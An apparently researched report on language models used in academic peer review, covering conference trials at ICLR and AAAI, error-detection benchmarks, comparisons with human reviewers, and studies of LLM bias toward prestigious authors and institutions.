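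According to NeurIPS (2026), Google added parts of another system, ScholarPeer, for the next round in response to complaints from ICML authors. ICLR then offered PAT to its authors from 11 to 18 September 2026. In *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) promised that reviewers and chairs would not see the feedback, and that Google would not train on the papers and would delete them within a week of the programme's end. They also warned that the tool could flag correct statements as errors and miss real flaws.

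The ICLR organisers wanted to give all authors equal access to capable models. The tool also comments on the clarity of the English, which should help authors who write in a second language. But each author could have only one paper checked, and each paper only once. Authors who pay for an LLM can revise and recheck their papers as often as they like, so the tool only partly closes the gap in access.

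### Feedback for reviewers at ICLR 2025

At ICLR 2025, an LLM system commented on reviews before the papers' authors saw them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the system, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), to reduce vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It had no access to the reviewer's scores. Its comments went only to the reviewer and the programme chairs, and the reviewer could ignore them.

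The system made five LLM calls for each review, all to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two calls each drafted a list of comments, a third merged the lists, a fourth removed errors and trivial points, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Automated tests then checked, for example, that the comments did more than repeat the review. If the feedback failed twice, the reviewer received no feedback. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

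The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were to receive feedback. This assigned 22,467 reviews to feedback and 22,364 to a control group. Of the reviews assigned to feedback, 18,946 received comments, 2,692 needed none and 829 had comments that failed the tests.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The first figure excludes reviews that were assigned to feedback but received none, many of which were already good. Reviewers revised at least 22% of all 22,467 reviews assigned to feedback, still well above the control group's rate.

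Reviewers who revised their reviews adopted an estimated 12,222 suggestions, about one in six of all the system made. An LLM produced this estimate by comparing the suggestions with the revised reviews. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89. The pairs came only from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so this result does not describe the typical review. Among all reviewers assigned to receive feedback, reviews grew on average by only 14 words more than in the control group.

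The system was meant to improve reviewers' existing criticisms without adding new ones, but improving a criticism can be hard to separate from adding one. One reviewer complained that a paper dealt only with image classification. The system suggested asking how the method might extend to object detection or segmentation and what difficulties would arise. The reviewer pasted both questions into the review word for word.

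Feedback had little effect on scores. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% in the control group, and the average change did not differ significantly between the groups. Authors wrote 6% longer rebuttals when the reviewer had been assigned to receive feedback, perhaps because specific criticisms gave them more to answer.

ICLR accepted 32.3% of the roughly 7,700 papers with at least one review assigned to receive feedback and 30.8% of the roughly 3,850 papers with none. The difference is not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points. The trial rules out a large effect on acceptance but not a gain of two or three points.

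### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI had an LLM write a complete review of each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. It finished all the reviews in under a day, at less than $1 per paper, and OpenAI donated the computing.

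The researchers found that a single request for a review gave poor results, so they split the work into five stages. Each stage could use the results of the earlier ones.

| Stage | What the LLM examined | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the gap in earlier work, the main contribution and whether the evidence supports it | None |
| Presentation | Clarity and organisation | None |
| Evaluations | Baselines, datasets, metrics and statistics | Python code |
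| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Python code |
| Significance | Related published work and the paper's novelty | Web search |

The LLM then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. At every stage it had both the PDF and a text version with the equations and tables written out, because it had misread papers in early tests that used the PDF alone. The LLM gave no scores or recommendations, and AAAI kept all its human reviewers.

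The team read the output for the first 30% of papers before letting the system continue. After all the reviews were complete, a second LLM checked them for offensive language, biased remarks, missing sections and anything that revealed an author's identity, and people read every review it flagged. This LLM did not have the papers, so it could not check whether the criticisms were true. The team also checked 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 reviews and found one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

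AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) addresses the risk of linguistic, geographic or topical bias by relying on senior committee members to inspect each review. Inspecting reviews one at a time can catch a prejudiced remark, but not a small bias that shows only across many reviews.

AAAI reviews papers in two phases. In the first, each paper received two human reviews and the AI review, and a senior committee member recommended whether it should go on to the second phase. Papers that went on received more human reviews, and their authors could reply to all of them. According to AAAI's instructions, reviewers saw the AI review only when the authors did, after writing their own, so it could not influence their first scores. The senior committee members and area chairs saw it immediately.

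This timing left some authors unable to correct the AI review. The FAQ told authors they could rebut it as they would a human review, but they could reply only in the second phase. If the senior committee member believed an error in the AI review, the paper could be rejected before its authors could object. An error in a human review could have the same effect, but one flawed AI system could repeat its errors across thousands of papers.

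The second phase also used an LLM. After the reviewers' discussion, it summarised their points of agreement and disagreement for the senior committee member and the area chair, who then made their recommendations. The survey that followed had no rating questions about these summaries.

### What the participants thought of the AI reviews

Authors, reviewers, senior committee members and area chairs could rate individual reviews on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria and worse on the other three. The table shows the five largest advantages of AI reviews and all three disadvantages.

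| Criterion | Average rating of AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | Better by 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | Better by 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | Better by 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | Better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | Better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | Worse by 0.38 |
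| Making technical errors of their own | Worse by 0.22 |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Worse by 0.11 |

According to the ratings, AI reviews found more errors in the papers but also made more errors. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

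These results come from volunteers, and people with strong views on AI reviewing were probably more likely to answer. Authors gave only 575 responses about AI reviews, or about one for every 40 papers. All the differences in the table are statistically significant, but a significance test cannot correct for who chose to respond.

Respondents also knew which review was the AI's. More than half (55.6%) said it showed capabilities beyond what they expected from AI, and people who expect little of a machine may rate its review more generously than they would the same text from an expert. Others may have marked it down on principle. Hiding who wrote each review would have avoided both problems.

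The AI reviews also had no scores, which complicates the comparison. An author may rate a human review poorly because it came with a low score, which could not happen with the AI reviews. But authors of accepted papers also rated the AI reviews as more thorough, so resentment at rejection cannot be the whole explanation.

Committee members gave 71% of the responses about AI reviews, while authors gave 65% of those about human reviews. The table therefore partly compares committee members' views of AI reviews with authors' views of human ones. Biswas and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately and found that authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

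Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who answered said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said that it had not. This is the closest the survey came to measuring an effect on decisions, but most of these respondents were ordinary reviewers, who saw the AI review of a paper rejected in the first phase only after the decision. Senior committee members and area chairs, who could have acted on the AI review earlier, gave only 129 of the responses about AI reviews.

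The most common complaint in 320 written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly, followed by nitpicking and excessive length. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, points out that AAAI authors did not have to answer the AI review point by point, as many journals require. A long list of minor criticisms takes much more time to answer when every item needs a reply, and Li found no study of AI reviews under those conditions.

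### Errors planted in published papers

The researchers also tested the system on known errors, because opinions cannot show whether the AI reviews were right. They took 120 papers with public source files from the previous year's AAAI conference and had an LLM create 783 altered copies, each with one flaw in the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness or significance. The AAAI-26 system and an LLM given a single prompt each reviewed every copy. Another LLM then judged whether each review had identified the inserted flaw.

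| Type of flaw | Number planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The system did better on every type of flaw, which supports the decision to split the work into stages. It was weakest at finding significance flaws, which matches the written complaints. The significance stage alone found 53% of these flaws, but the LLM dropped some of them when it combined the findings into one review.

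The test did not count false alarms, so a system could catch more of the planted flaws by listing more criticisms of every paper, even if this made its reviews worse. Participants had already complained about length and nitpicking. No human reviewers took the test, so it cannot show whether people would have found more or fewer of the flaws. Because an LLM wrote the flaws, they may also be easier for another LLM to spot than researchers' real mistakes.

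### After the first pilot

AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference with a revised system. As before, reviewers see the AI review only after submitting their own, and senior committee members get LLM summaries of the discussion. The call for papers lists two reviews plus an AI-generated one in the first phase, while the review-process page from AAAI (2026) lists three reviewers per paper, so AAAI may be counting the AI review as the third. Authors rejected in the first phase still cannot reply. Final decisions were due on 30 November 2026, and AAAI has not yet reported how the second year went.

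Since July 2026, the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) has given an LLM a narrower task. It adds one AI review to the usual human reviews of every submission, limited to whether the work is sound. This restriction is sensible given that the AAAI-26 system did much better on correctness than on significance. TMLR also needs help with its growing number of submissions. According to Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, the journal used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19.

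TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027 some authors must take an automated interview before their paper can go to full review. Unlike the AI reviews, the interview tests the authors and can stop a paper before any reviewer has read it. In September 2026, TMLR reported that one of its editors-in-chief had invited authors to discuss ten submissions headed for desk rejection, and that most of these authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their papers.

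The medical journal NEJM AI has gone further than any of these venues. According to PLOS, editors in its "Fast Track" decide within a week, using only their own assessment of the manuscript and two AI-generated reviews.

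## Do language models judge papers as well as human reviewers?

In tests with 2026 models, the best LLM reviewers found 60% to 80% of the errors that researchers had planted in papers, and readers usually preferred their comments to those of human reviewers. LLM scores agree only moderately with human scores, but the scores of two human committees also agree only moderately with each other. It is still unclear how well LLMs can tell which papers are new or important, which matters most when a conference has to choose between papers.

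Finding errors, judging a result's importance, predicting reviewers' scores and giving useful feedback are separate skills. An LLM can notice a wrong sign in an equation without knowing whether the result matters. It can guess the reviewers' average score from a paper's topic and polish without checking any of its claims. A review can also help authors improve their paper while missing a mistake that should have led to rejection.

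### Finding errors

Nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in a real paper, so researchers add errors of their own and count how many an LLM's review points out. AAAI's team tested its own system this way.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in 30 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review), half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper, each with one error in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in the description of a cited work, and one of a general kind, such as a mismatch between the methods and the results. This gave 357 errors rather than 360 because one paper had too few equations to alter. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. A subtle numerical error was a difference in the second decimal between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one might make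 percentages add up to more than 100. LLMs wrote the errors, and a panel of three LLMs from different companies decided whether each review had caught them.

The table shows results for some of the 12 systems tested. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the detailed prompt was 978 lines long.

| Reviewer | Errors found in astrophysics papers | Errors found in machine learning papers |
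|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

A busy reviewer would probably type something close to the short prompt, and with that prompt the result depended heavily on the model. The detailed prompt also changed how Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, did the reviews. With the short prompt, it read each paper and wrote a review. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts while reviewing the astrophysics papers, and it found 61% of the errors instead of 29%.

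OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews, caught almost no errors, even in machine learning papers. Its size may be the main reason, but the result shows that a model can learn to write like a conference reviewer without learning to check a paper.

Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical themselves. It divides the work among several LLMs, runs code to check calculations, and reads the cited papers. Its lead in astrophysics nearly disappeared when the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a more concise version of the detailed prompt, which raised GPT-5.5 to 68.9%. Reading the cited papers did help Skepthical find citation errors in astrophysics, where it found 47% of them and GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt found 18%. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 found 58% of the citation errors without opening the cited papers, probably because LLMs know that literature better.

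The researchers also measured false alarms by having every system review an unaltered copy of each paper. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. On the 15 machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt raised 69 objections, 9 of them false, and Skepthical raised 99, 4 of them false. Mathematical objections were false much more often, at 30% for the astrophysics papers and 67% for the machine learning papers across the stronger systems. An area chair who has no time to redo a derivation could easily believe a false objection.

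LLMs did most of this judging too, and a person checked the verdicts on planted errors for only one paper. Skepthical's own mathematics component also decided which of the mathematical objections raised by Skepthical and its competitors were false, so Skepthical's low rate of false alarms may be an underestimate.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found similar detection rates with 2026 models in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, and their best system, which also ran on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of them. When they checked 40 of the planted errors by hand, only 33 were clearly errors, so even a perfect reviewer might not have reached 100%.

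Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, and the weakest system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. All the systems missed the same seven errors, which were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing statement, because authors who leave out measures may be showing only the ones that worked. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not check how many of the comments beyond those that found planted errors were right.

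*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, but also tested it on real mistakes. For the planted errors, an LLM mapped which claims, evidence and methods supported which in 257 conference papers. An LLM then contradicted one statement at each distance from a paper's main claims, which gave 1,164 contradictions. The system caught more than 70% of those that contradicted a main claim, and fewer of those further away. A contradiction counted as caught if at least one of the system's four reviews of the paper pointed it out.

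The real mistakes came from papers that their authors had withdrawn with a public note explaining why. The system identified the stated problem in 16% of these papers, or in 26% if a similar concern counted. This test was harder in some ways, since most of the papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, and some notes were vague. But the planted errors were also easier to spot than real ones. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of planted errors did not fit the surrounding sentences, which can give an error away. An LLM would therefore probably find a smaller share of real mistakes than of planted ones.

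Teo and colleagues did not measure false alarms directly. In a separate trial, researchers uploaded their own papers and agreed with 56 of the 82 weaknesses they rated (68%). Authors are not neutral about their own work, so some of the weaknesses they rejected may have been real.

Like AAAI's test, these four studies did not have human reviewers look for the planted errors, so their results cannot show whether the AAAI survey respondents were right that LLMs find more errors than people do.

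### Matching human scores

Another way to test an LLM is to compare its score for a paper with the human reviewers' average. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does this for 12 LLMs on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, all scored on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.4 scored papers lower than the human reviewers did, by 0.45 points for ICLR 2023 and 0.54 for ICLR 2025. Most of the other models scored papers higher than the human reviewers did. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, scored them 1.5 to 2.4 points higher. A reviewer who lets an LLM pick the score may therefore help or hurt the authors, depending on the LLM. Most of the LLMs also reported more confidence than the human reviewers.

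Li and colleagues conclude that LLMs systematically overrate weak papers. Some of this overrating would also appear with a second group of human reviewers. A paper can have a low average because it is weak or because its reviewers happened to be harsh, so new reviewers would on average score it higher. Suppose that scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and that two committees' scores correlate at 0.55, as at NeurIPS in 2014. Papers that one committee scored at 3 would average about 5 − 0.55 × 2 = 3.9 from the other. The second committee would seem to overrate weak papers by 0.9 points, and for the same reason it would seem to underrate strong ones.

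This could also explain part of GPT-5.4's strictness. Three-quarters of the ICLR 2025 papers in the sample had been accepted, although the conference accepted only about a third of submissions. Such a sample contains many papers that got lenient reviewers, so a second human committee would probably have scored it lower too. This effect would make a reviewer look strict, so Llama's extra 1.8 points on the same papers must reflect real leniency. To measure how much LLMs overrate weak papers, researchers would need a second human committee to score the same papers.

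Even without these problems, human scores are a weak standard. If two committees' scores correlate at 0.55 and their errors are independent, a judge who knew every paper's quality exactly would correlate at only √0.55, or about 0.74, with either committee's scores. Teo and colleagues had another LLM turn their system's reviews into scores and found correlations of 0.43 to 0.59 with the human scores at three conferences, which is close to how well two human committees agree. An LLM could get well above 0.74 only by also matching the reviewers' errors, for instance because its training data included ICLR's public reviews.

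An LLM can also match human reviewers' scores more closely by sharing their biases. And two reviewers can give a paper the same score for different reasons, one of them wrong. So Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, ignored scores and had scientists judge each criticism separately.

### Writing useful comments

The most favourable result for LLMs comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). The study used papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review academics' drafts before journal submission. The service removes the authors' names and asks for constructive comments on the whole paper. In a survey, 88% of 74 authors rated their review's quality as high or very high, and former journal editors told the researchers that the experts' reviews were among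 the best they had seen.

The researchers compared 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers from 2019 to 2026, with reviews by Claude Opus 4.8. In one version Claude received the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and in another it had a prompt written for it and could search the web. GPT-5.5 judged each pair without being told who wrote which review. The researchers chose a judge from a different company to reduce the risk that an LLM would prefer its own kind of text. GPT-5.5 also decided which topics mattered for each paper before it saw the reviews.

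In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), GPT-5.5 compared pairs of AI and human reviews and preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors, who did not know that one review in each pair came from an LLM, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones. They were still preferred when the researchers compared only reviews of similar length, and when they had the human reviews rewritten in an AI style.

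The editors' judgments are the stronger evidence because they do not depend on an LLM's preferences, but there were only 30 of them. If they were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the AI reviews ended up with better papers.

Comparisons at medical journals have had mixed results. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) took 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, 20 accepted and 20 rejected, with their 77 human reviews, and generated 41 more reviews with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators rewrote all the reviews in one format to hide their origin, and two editors who did not know which were AI-generated scored them from 0 to 2 on seven criteria. The AI reviews scored higher on focus, balance, suggestions, precision and conclusiveness. They also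 scored higher on understanding the manuscript, and this difference was significant by the researchers' own test, although the researchers count only five criteria as favoring AI. The AI and human reviews were about equally polite. Unlike King and Worthington, the researchers did not look for outstanding human reviews, so they compared the AI reviews with those an editor normally gets.

Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok studied 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open and reached a different conclusion. They found that the human reports raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT's. They think LLMs can screen for basic errors but lack insight, critical judgment and awareness of context. The disagreement may be partly due to the LLMs used, since King and Worthington used a 2026 model at its maximum reasoning setting. The researchers also asked different questions, and a reader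 can find a report less helpful even if it raises more varied points.

In a study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. Each criticism came from the papers' published human reviews or from one of three LLMs of late 2025. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. On average, 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper met all three criteria, compared with 48% for the paper's best human reviewer and 36% for its worst.

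However, the scientists judged 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, compared with 92% of the best human reviewer's. The researchers had limited the LLMs to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine. This limit may have helped the LLMs because they could leave out the minor points that lower a human reviewer's average, although the researchers regard it as a handicap. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human one in 49% of cases.

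AI reviews contained fewer incorrect claims than human ones in King and Worthington's study but more in this one. The studies used different models and checked claims differently, which may explain the conflicting results. King and Worthington compared claims with the manuscript, which catches misreadings. The scientists in this study could also spot criticisms that misunderstood how people in their subfield work. AI criticisms were wrong mainly because of such misunderstandings, losing track of long papers, and exaggerating minor problems.

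People who use such tools on their own papers have similar complaints. Nguyen and colleagues ran their system online with Claude Opus 4.6 and collected votes on its comments. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, though they voted on only 2.5% of the total. Of the disliked comments, 39% described problems that did not exist, 17% were trivial, and 15% asked for too much detail.

### Novelty and significance

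When the scientists rated a criticism as "significant", they meant that fixing the problem would improve the paper. The evidence that LLMs can judge whether the paper itself matters is much weaker. AAAI's system was worst at finding planted flaws that concerned a paper's significance, and participants complained most about its judgment of novelty. Zubeldia and colleagues left novelty and significance out of their test because they generally have no clear right answer to check against.

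Nguyen and colleagues sorted the human and AI comments on 70 papers by subject. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty or the paper as a whole. However, the researchers had prompted the LLM in their own system to check papers passage by passage for problems such as mathematical errors and overstated claims. The AI tools' low share of the comments on novelty may therefore reflect their instructions more than what LLMs can do.

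In the opinion piece *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, Nesseler (2026) argues that LLMs will favour work that resembles existing research. This is plausible because LLMs learn from past papers, but human reviewers have long faced the same accusation. Reviewers also disagree about which papers stand out, as the two NeurIPS committees did in 2021, so an LLM that chose differently from either committee would not necessarily be wrong.

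### Improving papers and choosing among them

The studies of useful comments mostly measure how much the comments help authors. rapidPeer told its reviewers not to focus on whether a draft was good enough for a particular journal, and Claude received the same instructions in the matched version of the experiment. An author can ignore a mistaken comment with little harm, but an area chair who believes the same comment might reject the paper because of it. A conference also has to compare papers, and listing 50 weaknesses for each of 20,000 submissions does not rank them.

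Turner gives an example of a review that both judged a paper and advised its author. The psychologist Paul Bloom gave Claude a paper that he had already submitted to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it before submitting. The review was good advice for an author, but the example doesn't show whether the journal should have rejected the paper.

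Older LLMs did badly at this second task because they rejected almost nothing. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now several generations old, on 300 ophthalmology manuscripts. Human reviewers had recommended rejecting 73% of the manuscripts, and each LLM recommended rejecting 2%. In the cardiology study, by contrast, the AI reviews recommended rejection 41% of the time and major revision the rest of the time.

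The AI recommendations matched the cardiology journal's decision for 27 of the 40 manuscripts (67.5%). The human reviewers' majority recommendation matched it for 23 of the 32 manuscripts without a tie (71.9%). Zancanaro and colleagues conclude that AI reviews are no worse than human ones in this respect, but with so few manuscripts, the AI reviews could be anywhere from 25 percentage points worse to 15 points better. The human reviewers also had an advantage, because the editors had their reports when they decided. The journal's decisions are an imperfect standard, since all 40 articles have now been published, including the 20 that the journal rejected.

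Nguyen and colleagues tested more directly whether LLM reviews can distinguish stronger papers from weaker ones, using ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022. They counted an LLM reviewer's comments on each paper and assumed that weaker papers would get more. Their best system wrote more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs, but some of those pairs were easy, such as the papers with the highest and lowest human scores. When the researchers paired papers that a conference had highlighted with randomly chosen rejected ones, the figure was 66%, with an interval of 40% to 89% that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The papers had also been public for years before these LLMs came out, so the models may have learned which ones became well known.

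Turner would leave the choice of what to publish to an editor who is accountable for it, with help from trusted human reviewers, because he sees deciding what a field should read as a human responsibility. That argument would still apply if LLMs were better at picking important papers.

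## Do language models favour well-known authors and institutions?

When researchers give an LLM the same paper under different authors' names, the score usually stays the same. When it changes, the higher score goes more often to the author with a famous university, long publication record or well-known name. The average advantage ranges from almost nothing to around half a point, depending on the model and on how plainly the prompt describes the author's standing. Human reviewers who can see authors' names show a similar preference in some experiments and almost none in others. Most AI conferences hide authors' names, so the preference matters there only if an LLM can identify the author.

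### One author detail at a time

The most detailed test is *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025), in which nine LLMs reviewed 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. There were twelve papers from each of 21 subfields, half of them accepted and half rejected. Each prompt contained the full paper and one invented author with one affiliation, as a reviewer would see under single-blind review. The researchers changed the author's university, gender, seniority or publication record and kept the paper the same.

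For universities, the study compared eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua, with eight lower-ranked ones, such as Savannah State University, the University of Lagos and the University of Rostock. Each institution appeared once with a male name and once with a female name common in its country. Every paper therefore had 16 versions from each group, and pairing each version in one group with each in the other gave 256 comparisons.

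An LLM assigns a probability to every possible score for a paper, and the researchers recorded two kinds of rating from these probabilities. The hard rating is the score with the highest probability. The soft rating is the average of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an LLM assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15 to scores of 5, 6 and 7 when the author is at MIT. The hard rating is 6, and the soft rating is 0.30 × 5 + 0.55 × 6 + 0.15 × 7 = 5.85. If the probabilities become 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 when the same author is at Savannah State, the hard rating is still 6 but the soft rating falls to 5.75.

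The table shows how often each group of institutions received the higher rating on the accepted papers. The remaining comparisons were ties. The researchers reported no soft ratings for Gemini or GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Hard rating: highly ranked wins | Hard rating: lower-ranked wins | Soft rating: highly ranked wins | Soft rating: lower-ranked wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | – | – |
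| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 49.8% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | – | – |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% | 5.5% | 65.3% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6% | 9.5% | 52.8% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8% | 9.4% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 68.6% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 2.0% | 52.1% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 56.8% | 27.7% |

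Most hard ratings were ties, from 67% of comparisons for Gemini to 97% for Llama 3.1 70B. With every model, the highly ranked institutions won more of the remaining comparisons. The results for rejected papers were similar.

Some of the gap could reflect nationality instead of prestige, because the names matched the countries and all the African universities were in the lower-ranked group. Two German universities allow a cleaner comparison because they appeared with the same names. With Gemini, the Technical University of Munich beat the lower-ranked institutions in 26.4% of its comparisons, while Rostock beat the highly ranked ones in 11.5%. Prestige therefore seems to matter even when country and name stay the same.

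The reviews sometimes mentioned the affiliation. One Gemini review listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern because it might lack resources. QwQ's reviews repeatedly called an affiliation with MIT, ETH Zurich or Carnegie Mellon "a good sign". In one case QwQ's text said that Savannah State might not be a top institution but that this should not affect the review, and the score was still a point lower than for the same paper with a Tsinghua affiliation. In a few other cases, QwQ's text suggested that a paper from Savannah State was its authors' first attempt at a top conference, and the score was a point higher.

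Seniority and publication record often affected ratings more than the university did. When an accepted paper's author was at a highly ranked institution, Gemini rated the paper higher for a senior principal investigator than for an undergraduate in 41.3% of cases, and lower in 4.8%. GPT-4o mini favoured an author with 100 top-tier publications over one with none in 42.9% of cases and never did the opposite. These cues are artificial, since title pages do not list an author's publication count.

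The results for gender were mixed. GPT-4o mini gave the higher score to the female name slightly more often, and Mistral Small did so about twice as often when the author was at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. Gemini tended to score male names higher in some conditions and showed no preference in others.

### What a win rate leaves out

Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude from the soft ratings that LLMs are more biased than their visible scores suggest. For Ministral 8B, the highly ranked institutions won 4.3% of comparisons on hard ratings and 68.6% on soft ones. But the researchers rounded soft ratings to two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 counts as a win and there are almost no ties.

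A fairer comparison counts only the cases in which one side won. For Ministral, the highly ranked institutions won 74% of those on hard ratings (4.3 out of 5.8) and 72% on soft ratings (68.6 out of 95.2). Across the seven models with both ratings, counting accepted and rejected papers separately, the soft ratings favoured prestige less than the hard ones in 12 of 14 comparisons. The soft ratings show that the preference also exists where the whole-number scores tie, but not that it is stronger there.

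A win rate also does not measure the size of a difference, since a paper could win a quarter of its comparisons by one point or by four. The appendix to *Justice in Judgment* gives no average difference in scores, only selected reviews, whose scores differ by two points in two cases and by one point in the rest.

Hard ratings are whole numbers, so a winner leads by at least one point. If every lead was exactly one point, Gemini's average advantage for highly ranked institutions on accepted papers was 0.252 − 0.074, or about 0.18 points on a ten-point scale. By the same calculation, it was 0.09 for GPT-4o mini and less than 0.01 for Llama 3.1 70B. If a paper had a 0.18-point advantage in all three of its reviews, and scores varied as much as in the earlier example of a famous and an unknown laboratory, it would rank above an equally good paper without the advantage about 56% of the time.

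The researchers also simulated decisions for four of the models. They set a cut-off based on ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7% and counted how many papers crossed it when an author was added to a prompt that had none. With Gemini, adding an author from a highly ranked institution moved 16.7% of rejected papers to acceptance and 10.3% of accepted papers to rejection. For a lower-ranked institution, the figures were 10.3% and 17.5%.

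Papers moved in both directions whichever institution the researchers added. Many of these changes therefore came simply from altering the prompt, and only the difference between the two groups measures the preference for prestige. That difference was 6 to 7 percentage points for Gemini and 2 to 6 for the other three models, so the affiliation decided the outcome for a small share of papers.

### Universities and famous names

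A much larger experiment on a single model found a smaller effect. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini about ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They combined 40 invented names with four American universities and repeated each combination 50 times for each of five questions. The prompts told GPT-4o mini to act as either an editor or a reviewer. Harvard and Stanford were the high-prestige universities, and Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus, in the same two states, were the low-prestige ones.

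Papers from the low-prestige universities received scores about 1.0% lower from the "editor" and 0.6% lower from the "reviewer", which is at most one point on a scale of 100. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of them instead of 6.7%, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). Gender and race changed scores by 0.3% or less. Relative to men, women did somewhat worse at low-prestige universities than at high-prestige ones, and this result remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

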